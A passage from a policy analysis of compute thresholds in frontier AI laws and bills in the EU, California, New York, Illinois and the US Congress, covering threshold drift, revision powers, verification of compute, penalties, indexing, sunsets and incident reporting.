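| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

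The figures that include distillation or extra compute per answer are closer to best cases than to forecasts. Distillation is one way training has become more efficient, so the yearly rate may already include some of its effect. It also requires a larger model to learn from, and that model's developer may have crossed the threshold and reported. Extra compute per answer is expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses a thousand times as much compute costs $10. A company with millions of users wouldn't pay that for every question, but a criminal looking for a flaw in one bank's software might.

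A higher threshold would cover fewer models but exempt more capable ones, and a lower one would do the reverse. Which is better depends on the rule's purpose. If officials want early warning of abilities no model has had before, the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs. If they want to track every model that could help someone build a weapon, it should fall as such models take less compute to train.

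### Avoidance and unchecked figures

Developers distill models and use more compute to generate answers mainly because these techniques save money or improve results, and they would do so without any law. A legislator who learns of a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore can't tell whether its developer was avoiding the rule, and the rule doesn't cover the model in either case.

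State legislators have closed some of the loopholes in the threshold. California, New York and Illinois count the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications toward the 10^26 limit. That wording appears to cover model expansion, in which a developer enlarges an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

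New York's Legislature also covered distillation at first. The bill it passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing to train it cost more than $5 million. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, far below the main threshold. The replacement definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), omit this rule.

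Governor Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Lack of specificity is a weak reason to drop the distillation clause, since a $5 million test is as specific as the $500 million revenue test New York adopted instead. But the same amendments cut the fines and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, which gave reporters and legislators more obvious changes to discuss.

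Enforcement depends on the developer's own calculation of training compute. Ansari finds that neither the United States nor the European Union has an independent technical way to check it. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, so officials could use them for a rough check. But one provider's records don't show training on a developer's own machines or work split among several providers. Nvidia's H100 chips can count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they would offer little protection against tampering.

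The penalties also appear to leave out smaller frontier developers. New York requires every frontier developer to report safety incidents, but the fines in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* apply when a "large frontier developer" fails to do so. A California Legislature analysis describes California's penalties in the same terms. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report an incident, but appears to face no fine under these clauses if it doesn't. If more companies of that size cross the compute threshold, the laws will cover more developers whom the states have little power to punish.

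### Who can change the number

Someone has to revise a threshold to correct drift, and the revision clauses in these laws and bills differ in who can do it:

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Scheduled review | If legislators do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Up or down | None in the clause | The Commission's change takes effect |
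| SB 53 (California) | The Legislature | Up or down | Yearly advice, first due January 2027 | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The Legislature | Up or down | Yearly report from January 2028 | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The Legislature | Up or down | Yearly report, first due January 2029 | The threshold stays at 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | An under secretary of commerce, by regulation | Up only | At least every two years | The under secretary's increase takes effect |
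| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The energy secretary proposes, and Congress must approve by joint resolution | Up or down | None for the threshold | The threshold stays at 10^26 |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a rule the Commission writes under powers granted by a law. The Parliament or the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. Attention is needed only to stop a change, so the Commission could repair or weaken the threshold with few people watching. It made a similar choice in 2025, when it raised the lower threshold tenfold.

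The Commission can also designate individual models below 10^25, so it can cover one efficient model without also bringing in dozens of harmless ones. The American laws and bills in the table include no equivalent power.

The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary quietly raise the compute threshold, which would weaken the rule, but not lower it. The under secretary must choose thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances are often a reason to lower a compute threshold. Raising it could still be sensible if hundreds of harmless models were above 10^26 and officials had too few staff to deal with them.

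The bill would give outsiders some chance to notice a threshold increase. The under secretary would have to explain each review online, take public comments before changing a threshold, and wait at least 180 days before the change took effect. But the secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, apparently without a Senate confirmation hearing at which senators could ask about the thresholds. Developers would have a reason to comment on a proposed increase, and Culpepper's theory suggests that few others would.

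The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make the threshold harder to change than any other bill would. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate. It would require developers using more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing program before releasing a model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but the definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution and the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto.

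That clause would stop an administration from quietly exempting companies it favors, but it would also stop officials from correcting an obvious mistake until Congress acted. Congress passed no law on frontier developers in the three years after Biden's order, so it seems unlikely to pass one regularly to update a number.

The state laws are easier to amend, but amending them also requires a vote. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an early version of SB 53 let the attorney general make changes, but that provision was removed. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) lets the new state office add reporting requirements but doesn't mention the threshold. The office can therefore quietly require more reporting from developers already covered, but changing who is covered appears to require a new law.

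No single official could lower the 10^26 threshold under any of the American texts in the table. President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary disclosure, by contrast, sets no compute threshold and, according to Crowell & Moring, leaves its scope to the director of the National Security Agency. The director could adjust that scope quickly, but companies could still decline to take part.

### Annual advice

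California will be the first to test whether a scheduled review can make legislators return to the subject. The law, as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, requires the department to consider how simple a definition is, whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold works well for telling companies in advance whether they are covered, but is hard for outsiders to verify. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the state law's purposes, so a higher federal threshold could lead it to recommend a higher one in California.

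The department accepted suggestions until June 1, 2026, and said it would make them public with the submitters' names, which will show who was interested enough to write. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists each annual report's due date and filing date, so anyone can see if one is late. Legislators can still ignore a report that arrives on time, and they are more likely to act if a developer, a safety group or a recent accident gives them another reason to read it.

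### Indexes and sunsets

Indexing a compute threshold to the largest training run reduces how much public and legislative attention it needs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In its median forecast, this threshold covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would make it easier for a government to plan staffing.

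A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would stop covering some models that are as dangerous as those it once covered. Suppose the largest run uses 4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 4 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, the threshold reaches 6.4 × 10^26 after two years. A new model trained with 10^26 operations would then fall below the threshold, though it would be no less dangerous than a model of the same size covered at the start. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which a competitor may keep secret. The index would therefore do badly on California's tests of predictability and outside verification.

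An index could instead lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Dividing 10^26 by three each year from October 2023 would have brought the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 by October 2026. That is below the European threshold of 10^25, so it would cover all of the roughly 30 models known to exceed that level in April 2025 and many smaller ones.

A sunset ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, which forces them to pay attention. The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end after seven years. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, it would have fallen more than 2,000-fold by then, so Congress would revisit the subject very late. A sunset also favors whoever benefits from inaction. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats had support in both parties, yet it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a government shutdown.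 A testing program that some developers disliked would be easier to let lapse.

### Registries and incident reports

New York's public registry could draw attention to the thresholds more regularly. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), large frontier developers must file a statement with the state at least every two years, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. Nobody outside the government had such a list under Biden's order. A reporter could compare New York's list with the companies releasing advanced models and ask why one was missing.

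Registered companies also share the cost of running the state office, which gives each a small financial reason to point out a competitor that hasn't filed. The fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share, so embarrassment may be the stronger penalty. But the registry can't show drift, because it includes only companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations, and the statute doesn't require them to state how much compute they used.

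Incident reports could make more news, but the states keep them confidential. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the state office to send the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary from 2028, along with any recommended changes to the law. California's first anonymous totals come a year earlier. With only a few companies reporting, the total could easily be zero, and readers would not know whether nothing had gone wrong or nobody had reported it.

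Illinois's law will produce more material that outsiders can use. Its main duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, gives companies 30 days to publish a redacted copy of each annual audit. If an auditor finds that a company broke its own safety rules, journalists and legislators will know which company to ask about.

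That text also encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their models below 10^26 operations. A company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duty to report under any of the three state laws, even if its model causes serious harm. Legislators who rely on these reports will therefore learn mostly about models that the threshold already covers.
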